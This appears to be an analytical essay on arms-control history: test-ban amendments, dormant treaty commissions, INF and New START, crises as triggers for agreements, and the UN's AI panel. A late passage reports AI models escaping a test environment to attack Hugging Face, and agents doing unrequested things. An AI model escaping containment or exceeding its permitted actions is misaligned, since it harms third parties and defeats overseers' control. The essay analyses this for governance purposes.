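Non-nuclear states tried to turn the partial ban into a full one by amendment. Under the 1963 treaty, a third of the parties could demand a conference, but adopting an amendment required a majority that included the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. A group of states proposed the amendment in 1988, against strong American opposition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The conference met in New York in January 1991 and voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let its president continue consultations. The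 United States and Britain cast the two opposing votes, and either could have vetoed the amendment itself.

Testing stopped through national decisions instead. Protests in Kazakhstan had already disrupted the Soviet programme, and in October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium. France followed in April 1992. That autumn the U.S. Congress imposed a nine-month halt and a plan to end American testing by late 1996, over the objections of President George H. W. Bush. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop as well. President Clinton extended the American moratorium in 1993, and in January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a comprehensive ban.

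At first the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to allow small explosions. In May 1995, as part of the bargain that made the NPT permanent, they promised to complete a ban by 1996. In June France announced, to an international outcry, that it would resume testing in the Pacific, and in August both France and the United States accepted a ban on explosions of any size. China kept asking for an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996. The United States gave its weapons laboratories a large programme of computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments to maintain existing warheads, which helped answer the argument that had hurt Carter's talks. By then the country had carried out more than a thousand tests and had less to learn from another one.

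The 1996 treaty sets no yearly quota of inspections. Once it is in force, any party may request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it, so no single country can guarantee or veto one.

The dispute over entry into force did the most lasting damage to the treaty. Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT. The final text requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. India objected to being on the list and in August 1996 blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India could not block adoption there, but it and every other state on the list could still keep the treaty from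 entering into force by not ratifying it.

### The comprehensive ban in late 2026

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The CTBTO is the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty's entry into force. But Tonga is not on the list of 44, and nine of those states are still missing:

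| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed but never ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | Never signed |

President Putin said Russia was mirroring the American position. Russia remains a signatory, and said in 2023 that it would keep its monitoring stations running and would not test unless the United States did. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the Russian authorities still blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force.

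If new obligations must take effect before an agreement counts as deepened, the comprehensive ban has not yet deepened the 1963 agreement. Yet the five recognised nuclear powers have announced no nuclear test since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The monitoring system detected the tests of all three countries. By late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of its 337 planned facilities, as Ringdal and colleagues report in their history of the Norwegian institute. Member states, not the Vienna staff, judge whether an event was a violation. In August 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

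The moratorium has become less secure since the end of October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify the order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nonetheless told officials to draft proposals on preparing for tests. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up with American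 knowledge.

In February 2026 the United States told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a decoupled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. It described this as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026), the evasion method that Teller's group publicised in the 1950s.

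An on-site inspection might settle the accusation against China, but neither government can request one under the treaty until all 44 states have ratified it. In October, the Trump administration was instead pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

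## Commissions that stopped meeting before their treaties ended

The seismologists in Geneva kept meeting for years while no government was negotiating a test ban, but some treaty commissions went dormant while their treaties were still in force. They still existed in law but stopped meeting, or met without dealing with anything of substance. Two of the best-known nuclear treaties ended after their commissions went dormant, though the dormancy may not be why they ended.

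The table also includes two treaties about Europe. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

| Treaty and body | Last regular meeting | First accusation of violation | Suspension, withdrawal or expiry |
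|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty: Standing Consultative Commission | 2000 or later | U.S. finding on the Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984 | U.S. notice in December 2001, ended June 2002 |
| INF Treaty: Special Verification Commission | 2003, then two special sessions in 2016 and 2017 | Russian complaints from about 2000; U.S. charge in 2013 | U.S. notice in February 2019, ended August 2019 |
| New START: Bilateral Consultative Commission | October 2021 | Russian complaint about converted launchers, 2018; U.S. finding, January 2023 | Russia suspended in February 2023; expired February 2026 |
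| CFE: Joint Consultative Group | Russia stopped attending in March 2015, the others went on | Dispute over Soviet army units moved to the navy, 1990–1991 | Russia suspended in December 2007 and left in November 2023 |
| Open Skies: Open Skies Consultative Commission | Kept meeting after both powers left | U.S. finding on limits to flights over Kaliningrad, 2017 | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 |

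Only the INF and New START commissions clearly stopped meeting while the United States and Russia were both still parties. Under the CFE treaty, by contrast, Russia kept sending delegates to the Joint Consultative Group for seven years after it stopped carrying out the treaty in 2007.

### The 9M729 missile and the withheld evidence

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. The Special Verification Commission mostly dealt with those inspections. The State Department Bureau of Arms Control's *Briefing Book on International Organizations in Geneva* reports that the commission first met in June 1988 and had held 24 sessions by the summer of 2000, about two a year.

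The parties to the INF Treaty agreed on how to end inspections at the commission's 26th session in December 2000, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported. The last inspectors left on 31 May 2001. The treaty's missile ban had no end date, but the commission held only three more sessions by the end of 2003 and then did not meet again until 2016.

American officials told Russia in 2013 that they suspected it of testing a banned cruise missile, and they made the charge public the next year. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) points out that under the treaty the parties "shall meet" in the commission if either asks. Neither asked for three years, though many outside experts urged Washington to request a session. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American arms control negotiator, said a session would not be helpful, according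 to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *U.S. Calls For Meeting With Russia Over Missile Treaty Dispute*.

The United States requested a session in October 2016, and the delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, for the first time in thirteen years (Reif, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, 2016). Donald Trump had won the American election a week earlier, so the administration that had requested the meeting had two months left. Both sides raised their complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Another session in December 2017 did not end the dispute.

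The American case depended on showing that Russia had used the same missile in two series of tests. As Podvig and Woolf reconstruct it, Washington believed that Russia had first fired the missile, the 9M729, more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and later a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each series could be legal by itself. The treaty let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and it did not restrict ground-launched missiles with a range below 500 kilometres. But once a missile had flown the longer distance, the treaty banned testing it from a mobile launcher or deploying it on one. Russia apparently replied that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was a different one.

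Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies but never gave it to Russia or published it. It did not name the missile until late 2017 or describe the tests publicly until November 2018. Washington presumably wanted to protect its intelligence sources, as it had in the 1970s.

The secrecy made denial easy, even though Russia almost certainly knew which missile the Americans meant. Russian officials could reject a charge that the Americans would not set out in detail, and no independent expert could judge who was right. In the Krasnoyarsk case, by contrast, the two sides had agreed on what stood in Siberia. The Obama administration also seems to have wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing a remedy. Russian leaders were unwilling to admit it, and they could say they didn't know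 what remedy Washington would accept.

In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not establish how far the missile flew. Inspections might have helped, but the right to conduct them had ended in 2001, and negotiators had designed them to confirm the destruction of old missiles rather than to measure new ones. The treaty also defined a cruise missile's range vaguely.

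Russia had complaints of its own. From about 2000 it objected to armed drones and to the intermediate-range missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. Later it objected to American missile defence sites on land that used the MK-41 launcher, because the same launcher fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States denied that any of this broke the treaty. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an MK-41 on land, which gave some support to the complaint about the launchers.

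More openness might not have saved the treaty. Russia had expressed reservations about it for years, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. But because of the secrecy, the commission had few agreed facts to work with when it finally met.

### New START from the pandemic to the suspension

Under New START, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections, sent each other more than 23,100 notifications and held 19 commission meetings by early 2022, according to SIPRI. Inspections and meetings stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission's next session, which Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association reports ran from 5 to 14 October 2021, turned out to be its last.

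Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not immediately stop New START. The United States suspended a separate dialogue on nuclear stability, but both sides exchanged data on their forces in March and September, and Russia gave notice before testing a new heavy missile in April. In August the United States said it intended to resume inspections. Russia refused, citing the pandemic and American travel restrictions that hampered its inspectors (Wan, *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*). That same month, the American and Russian delegations at the NPT review conference agreed on a paragraph promising "full implementation" of New START.

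In early November 2022, the United States and Russia agreed to hold a commission session on inspections. Bloomberg (2022) reported that they chose Cairo because Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions over Ukraine. The session also mattered for the wider dialogue, which American officials had said they would resume only when the treaty was working normally. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* judges that the two countries could have resolved the travel problem.

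Russia called off the session on 28 November, the day before it was due to open. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave technical reasons (Bugos 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*) but also cited the situation in Ukraine. Wan reports that Moscow took the decision at the "political level". Russia at first called it a postponement, but by the end of January 2023 it was refusing to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine, and the United States formally found it in noncompliance.

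President Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, and Russia promptly refused. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures.

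Russia still promised to observe the treaty's limits. In September 2022 it had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. Until the inspections stopped, American inspectors could visit up to ten missile and submarine bases a year, pick a missile at each and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do. Without these visits and the data exchanges, the State Department could say with high confidence only that Russia had made no large increase in 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for parts of the year, but did not consider this a threat to American security. When the department raised the possible excess in December 2024, Russia declined to discuss it.

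### What the two sides have said about the limits since

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said that day that he wanted a new and improved one. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

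On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said the United States could draw on undeployed nuclear capacity if the president ordered it. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits only "as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Only Russia made such a promise this time, whereas both governments had made matching ones when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

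By July the Russian ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, was complaining that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and reconvert some bombers to nuclear use. He conceded that Washington was not yet talking about an outright increase in warheads (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). In August a source told Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

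Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits. Trump wants China in any new treaty. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

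### Whether silence brings treaties down

The table gives little evidence that treaties with active commissions lasted better, as they should have if dormancy caused treaties to collapse. The ABM Treaty's commission finished its 55th session in August 1997 with the agreements on theatre defences and was still at work in 2000, but the United States left the treaty because it wanted to build a national missile defence. The Open Skies commission was meeting normally when the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

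New START allowed only one extension, which the parties agreed to in 2021, and it expired on the date set then. A working commission could not have prolonged the treaty, though it might have made a successor easier to negotiate.

The INF Treaty is a harder case, because Russia developed the 9M729 during the years when the treaty's commission was not meeting. But commission meetings do not detect missiles, and the treaty's inspections had never covered the development of new ones. Podvig and Woolf make the narrower criticism that discussing the alleged violation outside the commission for so long hindered a constructive exchange. They seem right that an opportunity was lost, but this is a weaker explanation for the treaty's collapse.

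When New START's commission stopped meeting, the two sides stopped exchanging telemetry from missile tests, because the commission had to agree each year on how many tests the exchange would cover.

### Political decisions and finished work

The cancelled Cairo meeting is the clearest case of a commission going dormant after a political decision. Russia had already refused inspections, its own officials called the decision political, and its reasons shifted from visas, a matter the commission could discuss, to the war, which was outside its scope. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* reports that an American official, Pranay Vaddi, complained in January 2024 that Russia had linked arms control to other disputes in a way not seen since the Cold War. His account is partisan, since Washington had also cut off the stability dialogue because of Ukraine.

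The same commission had also stopped meeting earlier, from the start of the pandemic until October 2021, but that gap did not signal the end of the treaty. During it, Presidents Putin and Biden extended the treaty for five years.

The INF commission probably stopped meeting in 2003 because inspections had ended, and with them most of its work, rather than because of a political decision. Russia's objections to target missiles and drones were still unresolved, but delegates seem to have needed inspection business as well as disputes to bring them to Geneva. From 2013 to 2016, the commission stayed dormant for political reasons, as the government that said it wanted to save the treaty chose not to call a session.

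The rules on how often commissions had to meet probably mattered too. The INF commission had to meet only as needed, so going thirteen years without a meeting broke no rule. New START required at least two sessions a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. This let the United States record each missed year as a violation, although it did not bring Russia back to the meetings.

### Quiet bodies whose treaties survived

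Researchers study commissions mostly when a treaty is in trouble, so they tend to overlook idle commissions whose treaties survive. This makes dormancy look more dangerous than it is. For example, the Joint Consultative Commission for peaceful nuclear explosions was idle, but its treaty outlived the INF Treaty. The 1971 agreement on nuclear risk also stayed in force after the Standing Consultative Commission, which had served it, ended with the ABM Treaty in 2002.

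Review conferences can also lapse without harm. The parties to the 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed last held one in 1989, and no government is known to have put any there since.

These surviving treaties are not a fair comparison either, because most of them require little of their members. Neither superpower had much interest in seabed missiles, and both had given up peaceful nuclear explosions by 1990. Downs and colleagues' term for such agreements is "shallow", and shallow agreements can work without meetings. It is more worrying when a commission stops meeting if members still want the weapons its treaty restricts and cannot check each other's compliance from space.

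### Which signs came early enough

The session in Cairo was cancelled only three months before Russia suspended New START, and the cancellation was easy to misread. Andrey Baklitskiy, an expert at UNIDIR, said at the time that it did not put the treaty "in immediate danger" (Meduza's *At last minute, Moscow postpones planned consultations with Washington on strategic arms* (2022)). Russia's refusal of inspections in August was a better warning, because it came six months before the suspension and concerned a duty Russia could have carried out.

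The earliest signs that these treaties were in trouble were unrelated to commission meetings. Putin said in October 2007 that Russia would find it hard to stay in the INF Treaty unless other countries joined it, six years before the United States raised concerns about Russia's 9M729 missile. For two other treaties, the sign was an update that the parties negotiated but failed to ratify. The Clinton administration never sent the 1997 missile defence agreements to the Senate, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001. In 1999 the CFE members signed a revised treaty to replace limits based on the Cold War blocs. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007.

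However, a stalled update does not reliably signal that a treaty will end. Negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, and the convention is still in force.

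## Crises and routine reviews as causes of stronger agreements

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention extended their list of chemicals only after the Salisbury poisoning. Scheduled reviews may do little by themselves, and governments may act mostly after events that change their estimate of a danger within weeks.

### Why a crisis might help

Research on policy change starts from the fact that governments know of more dangers than they can deal with, so most dangers wait. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reached the agenda in Washington, argued that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. A crisis can make officials recognise a problem and can change the mood, but it leaves little time to write a proposal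 before attention moves on and the window closes.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to international rules on AI by comparing the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. It argues that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed and a few officials had the authority to act. COVID-19 did far more harm but led to few lasting institutions, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed each other.

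These conditions are plausible, but three cases are too few to show which of the four mattered. Also, the paper's main example of a treaty text prepared in advance did not depend on a crisis. A draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, was ready for years before the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on one in 2016.

### The hotline and the nuclear suppliers

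During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, which required neither side to give up any weapons. The United States had already proposed better communication between heads of government in a disarmament plan in April 1962, before the crisis, and both countries already had delegations at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

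India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 led to a slower response. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. A committee of exporting countries was already working out which goods the NPT's export rules covered, but France did not take part because it had not joined the treaty. In 1975 seven exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By September 1977, forty months after the test, fifteen countries had agreed on common guidelines, which each applied through its own export laws.

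The group then held no full meeting from 1978 to 1991, but it was still useful once governments had a new reason to use it. After the Gulf War revealed how much equipment Iraq had bought abroad, the group's members met again, and in 1992 they added controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War, its inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), routine inspections had almost entirely missed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) notes that some of the work went on in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

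The agency could correct part of this under its existing agreements. It began collecting more information and taking environmental samples, as an IAEA statement published by the Acronym Institute explains. In 1993 it started a wider reform called Programme 93+2, which it meant to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The reform missed that date, and the agency's staff gave its board a draft protocol only in December 1995. The board adopted the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, about six years after the discovery in Iraq.

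The IAEA may already have had the legal authority for some of the new measures. According to *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), governments and staff preferred a new instrument because they wanted to avoid a long argument over which measures needed new legal authority. A single text also prevented different interpretations.

A state that accepts the protocol must report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with a day's notice. These requirements strengthen the agreement, but only for the states that accept them. By December 2021, 152 states had signed the protocol and 138 were applying it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among those that had not signed.

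The reform took six years, which is a long time for an opportunity to change policy to last. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and later North Korea's concealment of its own nuclear work, gave governments a reason to act, but the agency's staff and board kept working on the reform after public attention had faded. The NPT conference gave them a target date, which they missed.

### Two conventions in five months

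The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other makes it easier to request and provide help.

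The drafters had a good start. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation and led to no treaty, but in the years after it the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The agency also had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

Neither convention required anyone to build a safer reactor. A treaty on reactor safety followed only on 17 June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. That treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with a working reactor, and took effect in October 1996. It sets general duties, and about every three years the parties meet to examine each other's safety reports. Chernobyl was one cause of the treaty. Another was Western governments' worry, after the Soviet Union broke up, about the Soviet-designed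 reactors still running in eastern Europe.

### Fukushima and the amendment of 2015

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. This time countries already had a treaty on reactor safety, and one of its regular review meetings opened less than four weeks later. If a crisis and a routine review reinforce each other, they should have done so here.

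The first results were not binding. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan in September 2011, and the convention's parties held an extra meeting in 2012 and revised their guidance on reporting. Switzerland formally proposed an amendment in December 2013, 33 months after the accident. The text, printed in the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), would have required nuclear power plants to be designed with the aims of preventing accidents and avoiding long-term contamination outside the site. Its last sentence, the costly part, applied these aims to existing plants as well.

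At the review meeting in spring 2014, two thirds of the parties voting sent the proposal to a special conference. A working group then met at least eight times and decided that the conference should proceed by consensus. The convention allowed a vote if consensus failed, but an amendment needed the support of two thirds of all 77 parties. It would have taken effect only after three quarters of the parties had ratified it, and only for the parties that ratified. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who presided, warned that a regime with two sets of rules would be a clear loss.

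On 9 February 2015 the conference gave up the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. For existing plants, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The parties promised to describe these improvements in their national reports and to review each other's standards at the next meeting. The declaration created no new legal obligation, but the convention's review process gave it some practical use.

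Diplomats blamed the United States for derailing the amendment, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). A senior American official said that ratifying an amendment would have distracted the parties from bringing more countries into the convention (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Russia also opposed the amendment (Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*). More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least thirty years old, and many governments feared the cost of upgrading them.

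Bloomberg quotes Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But ENSI's own *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* quotes him calling the result a success. The first assessment fits the record better if the result is judged against what Switzerland originally asked for.

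The policy-window argument explains part of the failure, because the Swiss text came late. By 2015 American companies had spent billions of dollars on safety improvements, and critics of the amendment could say the work was under way. But a text ready in 2011 would have faced the same objections about cost and ratification. Unlike the 1986 conventions, which required governments to share information, the Swiss amendment would have required some of them to rebuild old power stations.

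The parties also lacked the simplified procedure for tightening rules that parties to the ozone treaty had. The European Union could legislate for its members without waiting for each parliament to ratify, and in July 2014 it issued a directive on improving old reactors.

### A shock that stopped a treaty

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had the opposite effect to Chernobyl and led Carter to shelve the Senate vote on SALT II. The treaty was already in trouble, because a majority of the Senate Armed Services Committee had declared it contrary to American security interests days before the invasion. The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting but could do nothing about the delay.

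Whether a shock leads to a stronger agreement seems to depend partly on what governments learn from it. Governments learned from Chernobyl about a hazard that threatened everyone, and the main nuclear powers learned from India and Iraq about a danger from third countries. The invasions of Afghanistan and later Ukraine changed how the United States saw the other party to the agreement, first the Soviet Union and then Russia. The Cuban missile crisis fits less neatly, because each side had frightened the other, but both leaders also came away afraid of a war that neither wanted.

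### What the cases can show

The table sorts the cases by whether a shock came first and whether a standing body already dealt with the subject.

| | Standing body | No standing body |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Chernobyl, 1986: two conventions in 5 months, a third in 8 years | Cuba, 1962: hotline in 8 months |
| | Iraq, 1991: Additional Protocol in 6 years | India, 1974: export guidelines in 40 months |
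| | Salisbury, 2018: new chemicals listed in 21 months | |
| | Fukushima, 2011: non-binding declaration in 4 years | |
| | Afghanistan, 1979: SALT II vote postponed within days | |
| No shock | NPT, 1995: treaty made permanent | Antarctic Treaty, 1959: no military bases or nuclear tests in Antarctica |
| | Montreal Protocol, 2007 and 2016: earlier phase-out dates, new chemicals | Mine ban, 1997: states left the existing forum |
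| | NPT, 2005 and 2015: no agreement | |

Some placements are debatable. The hotline had a forum of sorts in Geneva, and the suppliers had a committee that lacked one important member.

The Antarctic Treaty and the mine ban show that governments can accept new obligations with neither a shock nor a standing body, and Fukushima shows that having both does not guarantee success. But there are too few cases to show how much either one raises the chances. Three of the five shocks with a standing body led to new legal obligations, as did one of the two without. The other led to the supplier guidelines, which are not legally binding. One more case could change which group has the higher success rate.

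The choice of cases is also biased, because people remember the shocks that were followed by agreements. Three Mile Island and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, both in 1979, led to no treaty. If we allow eight years between a shock and an agreement, we can also find a shock before almost any agreement.

The delays seem to depend on what governments were asked to accept. They agreed within months to communicate with each other, but took years to accept intrusive inspections or rules on how to run reactors. For the slower agreements, a standing body can keep the work going and have a proposal ready, as the Geneva seismic experts did for the test ban without a crisis to prompt them.

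### Whether AI incidents would work as shocks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety (NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Smaller incidents have already changed national policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) says controversies over discrimination and surveillance led to narrow measures, such as a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law requiring automated accounts to identify themselves.

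A more serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate harm was limited, but many observers called the incident a "warning shot", and OpenAI later used the phrase too (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

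Attention soon moved to whether the U.S. government should ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, many technology companies had signed a letter urging it not to (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies. Alarm about AI helped bring about the U.S.-China talks of 2026. But in late September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found governments mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", even though OpenAI and Anthropic were by then investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their AI agents had done things nobody asked for.

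The weak response is roughly what we would expect from Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions. The cause was fairly clear, because OpenAI admitted it, but the harm fell mainly on one company, and no international body had the authority to respond. Even WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, led to reforms in Britain but very few new international rules.

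*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that a warning shot must be vivid, sudden and surprising, and that people must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. A pandemic engineered with AI would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. A striking military success would probably make rivals want more AI. People may also get used to cyberattacks that worsen gradually. The essay concludes that there may be no warning shot that brings an adequate response.

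That conclusion depends partly on a demanding standard, since the essay favours an immediate halt to advances in general AI. A lesser obligation, such as a duty to warn other governments of a dangerous incident, might need a much smaller shock. The essay also grades imagined events by judgement and does not test its criteria on past agreements.

Governments would first have to learn of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that European law required a report of the Hugging Face breach but may not require reports of future incidents.

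## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The United Nations has two standing bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who summarise research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's report and many other topics. Neither body has the job of receiving incident reports, and there is no agreement for them to supervise. They are still the closest thing AI has to the standing bodies of arms control, because they have a mandate, a regular schedule and a date for review.

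### What the General Assembly created

World leaders promised both bodies in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly set them up without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is only four pages long.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
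|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and exchange experience |
| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | All UN members, with companies, academics and civil society |
| Product | A yearly report that does not prescribe policy, and shorter briefs on single subjects | A summary by the two co-chairs |
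| Meetings | As the panel decides, with up to two briefings a year for the Assembly | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |

The Secretary-General held an open call for panel members and proposed forty names for the Assembly to appoint. No country or employer could have more than two members, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which interests disqualify a candidate.

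Four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke recalls that negotiators widely agreed on protecting the panel from such companies but disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, and richer countries refused.

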